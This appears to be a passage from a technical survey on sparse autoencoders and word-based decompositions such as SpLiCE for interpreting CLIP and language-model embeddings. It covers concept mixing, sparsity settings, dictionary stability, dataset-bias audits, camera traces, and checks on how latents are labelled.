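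Chanin and colleagues then trained single-latent SAEs on several kinds of artificial data. With independent concepts, the latent learned one concept cleanly. When the second concept appeared only alongside the first, the latent also included a component of the second, about a quarter as large as its component of the first, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not remove it. When the concepts tended to avoid each other, the latent had a negative component of the second. A stronger penalty did remove the mixing in one case, where the concepts were weakly positively correlated and each could appear alone, because the mixed latent was active more often than a clean one.

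SAEs with two latents recovered both concepts, whether the correlation was positive or negative, even with a weak sparsity penalty. This is consistent with the calculation for the bird photographs, because with exactly two latents, a joint component would leave one of the concepts poorly reconstructed when it appears alone, so fusing them is no longer advantageous. Clean recovery in the toy case therefore depends on having about as many latents as concepts.

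Extra width can also introduce a fault called absorption. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), an SAE with four latents learned four artificial concepts perfectly when they appeared independently, but not when one concept appeared only if another was also present. The paper attributes this to the sparsity penalty, which favors using one latent in place of two. The narrow concept's latent takes on the broad concept's direction, and the broad concept's latent stays off when both concepts are present. If nearly every gull in the training photographs were at sea, a gull latent could absorb "sea" in this way. The list of components for a gull at sea would then omit "sea", although the reconstruction contained it.

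SAEs trained on real language models show signs of hedging. These SAEs decompose activations, the vectors that the model computes for each token of text. Nobody knows which concepts the activations contain, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, and for comparison they trained an unextended copy on the same text. If an old latent's direction had included part of a concept that now has its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. Their hedging degree is the average change in the old latents along the new latents' directions, minus the change along random directions.

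On Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, hedging was much worse in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined with width but was still present at 65,536 latents, the widest SAE tested. In one example, the researchers added a latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent responded to links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The existing latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had apparently included part of the more specific CSS-link concept.

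### Too few active latents

Even a dictionary with a latent for every concept can mix several concepts in a single latent if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) demonstrated this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five artificial concepts, represented by directions at right angles to one another. Each concept appeared in 40% of inputs, so an input contained 2.0 concepts on average, a figure they call the true L0. One concept had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

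An SAE with an average L0 of 2.0 recovered all five concepts. The researchers then started an SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the four other concepts each gained a positive component of the shared concept but no component of one another's concepts. When the researchers changed the correlation to −0.4, the same latents gained a negative component instead. Mixing occurred only when the concepts were correlated, and it got worse with stronger correlations and lower L0 values. Below an L0 of about 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true concepts.

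A limit on the number of active latents can favour mixing correlated concepts into one latent, because doing so lowers the average error. Suppose a photograph shows a bird and water, but the limit leaves no room for the water latent. If the bird latent is tilted slightly towards water, so that its direction is the bird direction plus 0.1 times the water direction, rescaled to length 1, the squared error on this photograph falls from 1 to 0.80. On a photograph with a bird and no water, the error rises from 0 to only 0.01. The tilt therefore lowers the average error as long as there is more than one photograph of the first kind for every 20 of the second. A smaller tilt would lower it even if photographs of the first kind were rarer.

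Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that the clean dictionary is not a local minimum of the error if some inputs contain more concepts than the SAE can activate. Their proof assumes an SAE without offsets, where mixing any omitted concept into the active components can reduce the error. The SAEs in their experiments had offsets, which can absorb a concept's average contribution. This is probably why only correlated concepts mixed in those experiments, and why the mixing had the same sign as the correlation.

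A larger test used 50 concepts with a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was set to 5, every latent mixed concepts. At an L0 of 18, some latents were still mixed, but many were correct. The researchers then limited the true dictionary to five active latents as well and compared the reconstruction errors. The true dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the badly mixed SAE had 2.73. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and choosing the one with the lower curve, which at low L0 would lead them to reject a perfect dictionary.

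For language models the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain a piece of the same concept, their directions become more similar, so the researchers averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i ≠ j

In the toy models, this average was lowest at the true L0. The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. L0 values around 200 also gave the best results in sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from a handful of latents. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may be more mixed than users assume.

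These results seem to conflict with those in *Feature Hedging*, where L0 had only a minor effect compared with width. But the hedging degree measures only what old latents lose to newly added ones, so it would largely miss the mixing that a low L0 produces, which is between two concepts that already have their own latents.

### What retraining shows

Several different dictionaries can reconstruct the same data well, so the one that training produces may depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the seed. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity.

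In SAEs trained on image-text models, the most heavily used latents are much more stable across seeds than the rest. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on the embeddings of CLIP and three similar models, then matched the latents from different seeds as well as possible. The average cosine similarity of the matches was 0.16 over all latents but 0.92 over the 512 with the highest average weights, which carried 99% of the total weight. Changing the proportion of images to captions in the training data also changed the rare latents but left the most heavily used ones much the same.

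This is reassuring about the main components in an explanation, but less so about biases. Photographs that don't fit a spurious correlation are rare by definition. A latent that responds only to waterbirds on land would therefore probably be unstable, and an audit might find it with one seed but not with another.

A latent that reappears across training runs can still be mixed. If mixing two concepts lowers the loss, it does so whatever the seed, and in the five-concept experiment training produced mixing even when it started from a perfect solution. Mixing also lowers the loss the most for concepts that often occur together, so some of the most reproducible latents could be mixed ones.

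An unstable latent may still reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable latents had little individual effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. But in a synthetic test, runs with different seeds recovered the same low-dimensional subspace and divided it into different latents. With the bird photographs, one run might learn "waterbird" and "water" while another learns "waterbird on water" and the difference between the two concepts. The individual latents would not match, but each pair would span the same plane, which could be seen by comparing the planes as well as the latents.

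### Choosing a dictionary

Adding latents to an SAE reduces hedging, but it leaves room for joint components and makes absorption worse. One proposed remedy for absorption is a Matryoshka SAE, in which small groups of latents must reconstruct the input on their own. This brings hedging back, because each small group is effectively a narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues reduced this hedging by giving the smaller groups less influence on the loss. The Matryoshka SAEs that Zaigrajew and colleagues built for CLIP nest levels of sparsity instead of groups of latents, so a low L0 at the sparsest level is the more obvious risk for them.

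The right L0 depends on the width. In the 50-concept toy model, an SAE with 25 latents was cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11, and it still mixed concepts because it was too narrow. The starting L0 also matters. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started too high and lowered L0 to the correct value during training, the SAE learned the true concepts, but when they started too low and raised it, many latents stayed wrong. However, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that fewer latents were stable across seeds at higher L0: about 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. An L0 chosen to reduce mixing may therefore give a dictionary that is harder to reproduce.

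Balancing the training data is a more direct way to weaken a known association. If waterbirds and water each appeared independently in half of the photographs, the pair would occur in 25% instead of 45%, so the L0 saving from a joint component would fall from 0.45 to 0.25. Some saving would remain because common concepts often coincide by chance, but the correlation that drives hedging would be gone. The method requires knowing which concepts to balance, and it does not remove associations in the encoder's own directions, which even a perfect SAE would reproduce.

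### Signs of a mixed component

High similarity between two latents' directions is a useful warning sign of fused concepts. In the bird example, the joint component has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the component for either concept alone, while the two separate components have a similarity of 0. For an audit, individual pairs are more informative than c_dec, the average over the whole dictionary, because one fused pair among thousands of latents barely changes it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low, because c_dec often has a broad minimum. High similarity can also come from the encoder, which may place related concepts close together.

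How often two latents are active together is less reliable. *MetaSAEs* (2026), which adds a training penalty for latents that a few others can reconstruct, uses the phi coefficient as its main measure of co-occurrence:

φ = (pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of inputs that activate each latent, and pᵢⱼ is the share that activates both. For the separate waterbird and water components, φ is 0.8. In the joint dictionary, no two components are active together, and no pair has a φ below −0.21. The joint dictionary therefore looks better on this measure, even though the separate one represents the concepts correctly. *MetaSAEs* acknowledges that splitting a mixed latent could raise or lower the total, but argues that most co-occurrence in large dictionaries comes from subtler blending, for which a lower φ is an improvement. That may be true on average, but it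 doesn't help much with one strong spurious correlation.

Group labels allow a more specific test of a "waterbird" latent, which is to compare how often and how strongly it activates for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. A latent that encodes only the bird behaves about the same in both groups. If its activation drops sharply on land, it also partly encodes water. If it activates only on land, that suggests another latent represents the usual combination of waterbird and water. The comparison needs enough images of waterbirds on land, and a difference could also come from the encoder, if CLIP represents the bird itself less strongly against an unfamiliar background.

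The comparison tests only when a latent is active, so a latent can pass it even if its direction still adds the concept of water to the reconstruction. Steering with such a latent would change both concepts. Adding latents and continuing training, as in the hedging experiments, can reveal this second kind of mixing. If a new "water" latent takes over part of the old latent's direction, the old direction had included some of the water concept.

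*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) tests whether a small set of SAE latents, combined using only non-negative weights, can rebuild the directions of human-labelled concepts. The paper calls the labelled concepts a partial reference, because an SAE should also find concepts that nobody labelled. Non-negative weights cannot subtract the water from a "waterbird on water" latent. But a good match does not rule out fusion, because a dictionary may contain both that fused latent and a clean "water" latent.

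### From toy models to real encoders

All the demonstrations with known concepts rest on assumptions that may not hold for real encoders. The researchers chose the concepts, gave each a linear direction, and usually placed the directions at right angles. For CLIP, we have no list of true concepts to check a latent against. CLIP may represent "waterbird on water" as a distinct scene, with a direction that is not just the sum of the bird and water directions. A joint latent would then describe the encoder accurately, though inconveniently for someone who wants to separate the bird from its background.

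A single correct L0 also probably doesn't exist outside toy models. In Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. Their estimate of about 200 applies to language model activations, and nothing suggests that it holds for a CLIP embedding, which summarises a whole image.

Calculations of the lowest possible loss are also limited because training may never reach that loss. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty on 256 artificial concepts in a 64-dimensional space. In most settings, some concepts could appear only with a partner, which in theory should lead to merging. No SAE recovered all the concepts or had a latent that met the test for a merged pair. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but typical latents matched the true directions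 poorly, and the share of latents active on each input was at least ten times the share of concepts present.

The experiment was a hard test for the merging prediction because each dependent pair appeared together in only about one sample per thousand. The calculation for the bird photographs implies that merging any single pair would have saved very little. Plascencia also counted a latent as merged only if it lay very close to a combination of exactly two concepts, so latents with small pieces of many concepts were not counted, though they would be no easier to interpret. Doubling the dictionary to 512 latents improved the match more than any change to the penalty or to the share of dependent pairs, but the larger dictionary still recovered fewer than 4% of the concepts.

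For CLIP, the evidence that components mix concepts comes mostly from the side effects of edits. For example, when Bărbălau and colleagues removed gender latents, they also lost information about hair colour. Either mixed components or an encoder that places the two concepts close together would explain that loss. Distinguishing these explanations would require a dictionary trained on data in which gender and hair colour vary independently.

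## Auditing images with a fixed vocabulary of concepts

Every direction in SpLiCE's dictionary is the embedding of a known word, so an auditor can decompose every photograph in a collection and see which words come up most for each category. Published audits with SpLiCE found real stereotypes in a well-known dataset. However, a word can also come from CLIP rather than the photographs, and there may be no word for some biases.

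### From photographs to words

SpLiCE's vocabulary comes from the captions of LAION-400m, a collection of web images on which many CLIP models were trained. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out captions that were not safe for work and took the most frequent words and two-word phrases from the rest. They dropped near-duplicate words, whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and phrases whose embeddings were that similar to the average embedding of their two words. This left 10,000 words and 5,000 phrases.

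The raw embeddings of these words make a poor dictionary for images because CLIP places images and text in separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. Two unrelated photographs have an average cosine similarity of about 0.3, as do two unrelated captions, but the average between a photograph and a caption is close to zero. To reduce the gap, SpLiCE centres the embeddings by subtracting the average image embedding from each image and the average word embedding from each word, then rescales all the vectors to length 1.

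With the centred image embedding as x and the centred vocabulary as D, the solver's objective from the first section becomes

‖x − Dz‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁

To get back to an ordinary CLIP embedding, SpLiCE adds the average image to Dz and rescales the result.

SpLiCE's weights cannot be negative because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP also doesn't place opposites in opposite directions. Across 71 antonym pairs, the average cosine similarity after centring was 0.14, and a word and the same word preceded by "not" had a similarity of 0.61. A SpLiCE list can therefore include "water" but cannot reliably record that water is missing.

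SpLiCE audits a dataset by decomposing each image and averaging the weights within each category. These averages can follow real frequencies quite well. In a set of car photographs covering 1991 to 2012, the weights of "convertible" and "yellow" rose and fell with the true shares of convertibles and yellow cars. However, the weights have no natural unit, so they show that yellow cars became more common but not how common they were.

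### Conditions for a short list

Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions that together guarantee that a short list of words can describe an image:

- Each image contains only a few concepts.
- CLIP's embedding depends on these concepts alone and ignores everything else, such as lighting or the orientation of the camera.
- The embedding is linear, so an image with several concepts has the weighted sum of their vectors.
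- The image encoder and the text encoder produce the same vector for the same concept.

They do not claim that CLIP meets all of these exactly, and it clearly fails two. Its image and text encoders are not aligned, which is why SpLiCE needs centring. This brings the average image and the average word together, but it does not ensure that the embeddings of gull photographs point in the same direction as the embedding of the word "gull". CLIP's image embeddings also depend on more than the concepts in an image, including how it was taken and saved.

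Linearity holds approximately. To test it, the researchers pasted two pictures into opposite corners of a blank image and fitted the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings. The weights were close to one half, as expected, but the average cosine similarity between the fit and the real embedding was only 0.76 on ImageNet, which leaves about 42% of the embedding's squared length unexplained. Pasted pictures are also an easier case than a gull in front of bamboo, where bird and background form one scene.

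The assumption that images contain few concepts seems reasonable for ordinary photographs, though nobody can verify it without a complete list of the concepts CLIP has learned.

### Where bias enters the word list

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) reports that CLIP encodes nudity and violence in specific directions, and points out that a decomposition can identify such concepts only if its vocabulary includes them. SpLiCE's filter removed captions describing such concepts, and SpLiCE's vocabulary is only in English. SpLiCE still produces a list of words for a picture of a naked person, but the list contains the nearest words available in the vocabulary.

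Bias can also come from the text encoder, which supplies the directions. If CLIP associates "nurse" with women, the direction for "nurse" includes some of the direction for "woman". The sparsity penalty can then hide gender from the reader, because it favours one word over two. Bhalla and colleagues found that SpLiCE's lists consist mostly of nouns, and they suggest that a noun can replace several other words, as "lemon" can replace "yellow" and "fruit". In the same way, "nurse" could replace "woman" and "hospital", which would leave gender in the reconstruction but not in the list.

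An auditor can look for such associations by decomposing text embeddings as well as images. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) applies SpLiCE's procedure to captions before and after prompt learning, which replaces the wording around a category name with numbers adjusted during training. It compares the words SpLiCE lists before and after, but does not test whether changing them would alter CLIP's predictions.

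The image embedding is another source. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for ImageNet's kimono category, although every photograph showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's representations or to how its training captions described people in kimonos. The text encoder could also have introduced the word, if captions about dolls often mention kimonos and the "doll" direction therefore points partly towards kimonos.

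A word that seems unrelated to an image can still describe it accurately. "Benefit", which ranked fifth for face powder, is a cosmetics brand whose name appeared in the pictures. CLIP responds to text in images, so an auditor needs to look for written words as well as objects.

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, found similar patterns with GRACE, a method that learns from a whole dataset how to weight words instead of solving for each image separately. "Tokyo" was the strongest word for rickshaws, "chile" and "indonesia" were among the strongest for volcanoes, and "casio g" appeared for several devices with digital displays. The averages alone don't show whether the photographs come from those places or CLIP supplies the place name whenever it detects, for example, a rickshaw.

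### The swimwear audit

CIFAR100 contains very small photographs in 100 categories, with 600 images in each. When Bhalla and colleagues decomposed its 'woman' category, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts. For 'man', the only clothing words in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then looked through the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

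The dataset therefore does contain the stereotype, just as the monarch butterfly photographs did contain purple flowers. But a hand count cannot show that the photographs account for all of the word's weight, because CLIP might also add "swimwear" to pictures of fully dressed women. An auditor can check this by looking at the word's weight in images without swimwear.

In the table below, the 600 images per category and the 70 images of women come from the real audit. The other counts are invented.

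| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Images with swimwear or underwear | 70 | 10 |
| "Swimwear" active on these | 60 | 8 |
| Images without swimwear or underwear | 530 | 590 |
| "Swimwear" active on these | 45 (8.5%) | 5 (0.8%) |

The false-positive rate is ten times as high for women. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 10 percentage points.

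These counts also show how much each source contributes. "Swimwear" is active on 105 images of women (17.5%) and 13 of men (2.2%), a gap of 15.3 points. If the false-positive rate were the same for women as for men, the word would be active on only four or five images of fully dressed women instead of 45, and the gap would shrink to 8.6 points. Nearly half of the apparent dataset bias would then come from photographs without swimwear, and replacing the 70 photographs would not remove that part.

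The solver's formula shows how such false positives can arise. Let r = x − Dz be the part of the image that the list has not yet explained. At the solution, every word on the list has a score d·r equal to λ, where d is the word's direction, and no other word scores above λ. Suppose "woman" is on the list, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 (again an invented number) with that of "swimwear". The part of "woman" that remains in r then adds 0.4λ to the score for "swimwear", so the rest of the photograph needs to supply only 0.6λ. If "man" and "swimwear" are at right angles, the rest of a photograph of a man has to supply the full λ. Bare shoulders could therefore be enough to add "swimwear" to the list for a photograph of a woman but not for one of a man.

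A difference in false positives can have causes other than the encoder. If the dressed women are photographed on beaches more often than the men, SpLiCE may be assigning "swimwear" because of the sand, so the auditor should compare women and men against similar backgrounds. The vocabulary may also contribute, because it may have no better word than "swimwear" for someone who is undressed. Whoever sorts the photographs should do so before seeing the word lists, since it is easier to count a low neckline as swimwear after seeing that word on the list.

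The images that do contain the object need checking too. If the solver assigns men's swimwear to "trunks", counting only "swimwear" exaggerates the difference. Bhalla and colleagues avoided this by comparing the combined weights of "swimwear", "bra", "trunks" and "underwear".

Waterbirds allows a similar check because its test set has balanced backgrounds. The average weight of "bamboo" was 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds in the training set, but 0.010 and 0.008 in the test set. Most of the difference disappears, as it should if the weight reflects what is in the photographs. The small remaining difference may come from CLIP or from the particular forest scenes paired with each kind of bird.

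### Removing words

Once a concept has its own word, a user can set that word's weight to zero. Bhalla and colleagues tried this on the CelebA portraits by removing "glasses" and "eyewear" from the decompositions. They measured accuracy on two tasks, recognising gender and recognising glasses:

| Classifier | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original CLIP embeddings | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE reconstructions | 0.97 | 0.88 |
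| Zero-shot, glasses words removed | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Linear probe on word weights | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Linear probe, glasses words removed | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The edit affected glasses much more than gender. But the probe did lose four points on gender, so it had probably been using glasses as a weak clue.

We cannot tell how much information about glasses is left without knowing how many of the portraits show them, which Bhalla and colleagues do not report. If half do, guessing scores 0.50, and the edited reconstructions keep half of the original advantage over guessing (0.19 out of 0.38). If only 6% do, always answering "no glasses" scores 0.94, which is better than unedited CLIP. An accuracy of 0.69 could then come from a classifier that detects every pair of glasses or from one that detects none, because nearly all of the score comes from faces without them. Separate accuracies for faces with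 and without glasses would avoid this problem.

If the portraits were balanced, other components must still carry information about glasses. These could include related words such as "sunglasses" and words for people whom CLIP tends to associate with glasses, such as "professor". Deleting "glasses" from the vocabulary before the solver runs might leave even more of this information behind, because the solver would shift weight to the nearest substitutes. A direct test would be to train a new classifier to detect glasses from the remaining words, using equal numbers of faces with and without glasses.

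SpLiCE can spread information across many words. Peirone and colleagues trained sparse classifiers to recognise the setting of a video, such as cooking or sports, from the word weights alone. The classifiers used about 633 words with SpLiCE and about 28 with GRACE, although the SpLiCE classifiers were also more accurate. Deleting a handful of words would therefore probably not remove "kitchen" from a SpLiCE decomposition.

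Bhalla and colleagues also tried to remove the background from Waterbirds. They trained a linear classifier on the word weights, then removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every phrase containing "forest". Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 0.48 to 0.60, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell only from 0.98 to 0.97. The classifier used word weights both before and after the edit, so reconstruction error cannot explain the gain.

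The edited classifier still got 40% of the waterbirds on land wrong. Some land words, such as "trees" or "leaves", probably remained. The classifier may also have learned to treat "ocean" and "lake" as evidence for a waterbird. The edit left those words in place, and the list for a gull in a forest still lacks them. The edit would help little with landbirds on water, the other minority group, because their lists contain few forest words. Bhalla and colleagues report no figures for birds on water.

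### What the words leave out

SpLiCE often preserves CLIP's classifications. With lists of 20 to 35 words, its zero-shot accuracy was 0.66 on a set of scene categories, compared with 0.67 for CLIP, and 0.86 on a set of common objects, compared with 0.90 for CLIP. However, its reconstructions are often no closer to CLIP's embeddings than reconstructions from random directions.

Random directions are a stronger baseline than they may seem. Among 15,000 random directions in a 512-dimensional space, the best match for any given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.17. By a rough calculation, choosing 20 directions one after another raises the reconstruction's similarity to nearly 0.7. About half of the vector's squared length remains unexplained, so a word list that does no better can omit a great deal and still get most categories right.

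The loss is more visible with finer categories. In a comparison by Peirone and colleagues, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.9% with CLIP to 42.9% with SpLiCE. SpLiCE's faithfulness, which measures how well the reconstructions preserve CLIP's original predictions, was 51.3%. GRACE's faithfulness was 60.2%, so it also changed many predictions. SpLiCE struggles partly because its vocabulary lacks words for many animal species, and Bhalla and colleagues found that adding the category names helped considerably. But when the reconstruction leads to a different prediction from CLIP's, its word list is a doubtful explanation of CLIP's prediction.

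Researchers disagree about what is missing when an image is reconstructed from words, and why. Bhalla and colleagues regard the missing part as non-semantic noise. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* argues that a fixed vocabulary loses useful information when its words do not match the concepts in the embeddings. Peirone and colleagues think words cannot fully reconstruct an image because images and text have different geometries.

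That description is fair for short lists, but a long enough list could reconstruct the image exactly. Rocchi and colleagues use the term "concept cone" for the set of vectors that a dictionary can build with non-negative weights. SpLiCE subtracts the average word vector from every word vector, so the centred vectors add up to zero before rescaling. A negative amount of one word is therefore the same as a positive combination of all the others. If the 15,000 words span all 512 dimensions, as they very probably do, their cone covers the whole space. Consistent with this, lists of 512 words brought zero-shot accuracy back to CLIP's own level.

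When the list is short, a cue with no word of its own therefore stays in the remainder, where a reader cannot see it. If the list is very long, the solver can reproduce the cue through small weights on many unrelated words, and a reader is unlikely to recognise it.

Many users will keep CLIP's original embeddings for classification and use SpLiCE only to explain them. The remainder can then change the score by as much as the error bound allows.

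### Camera traces

The remainder may not be harmless noise, because it could be related to the categories that a classifier predicts. Research on camera traces shows that CLIP-type encoders contain information that people can't see but that affects predictions.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders. They processed ImageNet photographs in different ways and trained linear classifiers to identify the processing from the embeddings. With the best CLIP-type encoders, the classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy for the level of JPEG compression (chance was about 17%) and for sharpening and resizing (chance was 33%). The encoders also retained some information about the camera. With 95% of each picture masked to hide its content, classifiers identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time for every CLIP-type encoder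 and more than 30% for some (chance was 11%).

These traces affected image search. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph from each pair to search for the other. One encoder's success rate fell from nearly perfect to below 85% when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query. A photograph of something else could rank above a nearly identical picture of the same subject if only the former was taken with the query's type of camera.

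*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) investigates why encoders learn these traces. In about 40 million LAION images with camera metadata, camera settings varied with subject matter. For example, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The pixel-level effects of a long lens therefore help predict the caption, and training rewards the encoder for using them.

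To test this explanation, they trained CLIP-style models on three sets of 6.4 million images in which the link between subject and camera settings was weaker than usual, unchanged or stronger. The type of camera was consistently more likely to interfere with image search in models trained with the stronger link. Camera traces are thus spuriously correlated with the subject, as water backgrounds are with waterbirds, but they aren't visible in the photograph.

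This is strong evidence against treating everything outside the word list as harmless. If waterbird photographs usually came from long lenses and landbird photographs from phones, a classifier on CLIP embeddings could learn to recognise the lens. The audit might list only "gull" and "ocean", and removing "ocean" would leave the lens shortcut in place. A vocabulary drawn from captions is unlikely to help much, because people rarely describe JPEG settings, although it does cover some visible aspects of photography. SpLiCE's lists have included "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw".

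Neither study of camera traces used a sparse decomposition, so it remains untested whether the traces lie in SpLiCE's remainder. They could also affect the weights on ordinary words. If CLIP has linked football with long lenses, the direction for "football" may include some of the long-lens trace, and a long-lens photograph of another sport could get extra weight on that word. To test where traces end up, a researcher could save the same photographs at two levels of compression and decompose both versions. The researcher could then train one classifier to identify the compression level from the word weights alone and another to identify it from the remainder alone.

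A user can reduce the trace even if the vocabulary has no word for it. Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer after the frozen encoder and trained it so that a classifier could no longer identify the JPEG settings. This also made the embeddings less sensitive to the type of camera, and accuracy on ImageNet categories stayed the same or improved slightly. The method needs examples with known settings, which are easy to make for JPEG compression by saving a photograph again at another quality.

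## Checking that a component means what its label says

People usually name an SAE latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and describing what they share. That description can fit all of those inputs and still be wrong about what the latent responds to.

### How latents get their names

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) outlines the standard procedure for language models. A researcher collects texts that activate a latent and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. A second language model then uses the description to predict which of some new texts activate the latent. The better it predicts, the higher the description scores.

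Not every study tests its labels on new examples. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, named latents from SAEs that they had trained on embeddings of CT and MRI scans. For each latent, they took the 20 images that activated it most and kept the five least alike. They had MedGemma, a medical image-text model, describe the latent from these images and details such as the type of scan, the anatomy and the patient's demographics. A separate run of MedGemma then saw the same five images and ranked five descriptions, the latent's own and four from other latents. It ranked the latent's own description first for 83 of 100 latents from one SAE and 70 of 100 from another, compared with 20 of 100 expected from guessing.

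These scores are good, but the test was fairly easy. The wrong answers came from randomly chosen latents, so the choice might only be between a description of abdominal scans and one of knee scans. The 100 latents tested were also chosen because their top images were the most consistent in the organs they showed. And a description could mention a patient's age because the age was in the supplied details, whether or not the latent responds to it.

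New examples make a better test, but they often contain the same correlation that led to the wrong label. Suppose a latent responds only to waterbirds, and someone has labelled it "water background". In the Waterbirds training set, where 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background, this label correctly predicts whether the latent is active for 95% of the images. It would do just as well on new images from the same source, but on the balanced test set it would be right only half the time. The images that activate the latent most strongly show the bird, the sea and the horizon together, so they don't reveal which of these causes the activation.

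A label based on a latent's strongest examples can also miss most of what the latent does. Suppose a latent is active in 1,000 photographs. In 100 of them there is a stethoscope, and the activation averages 4. The other 900 show men in white coats without a stethoscope, and the activation averages 0.55. The top 20 images all contain a stethoscope, so the latent is labeled "stethoscope", even though the 900 weaker activations add up to 495, against 400 for the stethoscope images. A classifier that counts this latent as evidence for "doctor" gives men a small advantage, and an explanation that relies on the label would attribute that advantage to a stethoscope.

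### Finding the part of the image that drives a latent

For some SAEs, a researcher can see where in an image a latent is active, but that location can also suggest the wrong label. CLIP's image encoder is usually a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. At every layer, a step called self-attention mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of floor can contain information about a face elsewhere in the picture. An SAE trained on patch vectors may then have a "face" latent that is active on the floor.

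Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, developed CaFE, a method for finding the image patches that drive a latent. They trained an SAE for each layer of a CLIP encoder on 500 million patches from ImageNet. CaFE works backwards from the latent's activation through the SAE's encoder and the transformer's layers. At each step it divides the activation among the inputs according to how much they contributed, until every image patch has a score. In one example, a latent they call "Despair" is most active on a patch of floor, but CaFE traces its activation to some spilled pills. They report that this latent activates only when the pills appear together with a frowning face.

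Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 latents of each layer by hand to find out how often the two locations differ. Mismatches were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, near the end of the encoder, where they affected about 14% of latents. With a sample of 100, the true share could be from about 9% to 22%. The first latents may also be unrepresentative, since some Matryoshka SAEs put their broadest latents first. The researchers also call the judgement subjective.

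The test of CaFE started from a blank image and added back patches of the original, highest-scoring first. The latent's activation returned faster in this order than when the patches where the latent had been most active were added first. Even latents with no mismatch showed a modest gain. AttnLRP, the backward method that CaFE uses by default, also did better than three alternatives, including plain gradients.

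This is good evidence that the top-scoring patches can activate the latent, but it doesn't show which of their many properties does so. If the patches that activate a "gull" latent lie on the sea, the label is clearly wrong. If they lie on the bird, the latent might still respond to white feathers or to any bird with its wings spread. A cue spread evenly over the picture, such as the compression traces in the previous section, would probably not stand out on any patch.

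### Unexpected components in CLIP

A wrong label does the most harm when the latent influences the model's answer. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures both what CLIP's latents respond to and how much they contribute to its scores. Its SAEs have 30,000 latents, 64 of them active per image, and were trained on the vector that summarises the image at the end of CLIP's encoder.

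To name a latent, they averaged the embeddings of its top images and compared the average, x̄, with a list of candidate labels:

s(t) = cos(x̄, t) − cos(x̄, t_empty)

Here t is the embedding of a label and t_empty that of an empty caption. The latent gets the label with the highest score, and if that score is low, no label on the list fits. The embeddings came from a second, smaller CLIP-style model. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that this model may have spurious correlations of its own. If it associates nurses with women, a latent that responds to women could get the label "nurse".

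The contribution of latent j to a caption's score y is its activation aⱼ times the rate at which y changes with aⱼ. This estimates how much the score would fall if someone set the latent to zero. Leaving out a normalisation step in the encoder, the contribution is

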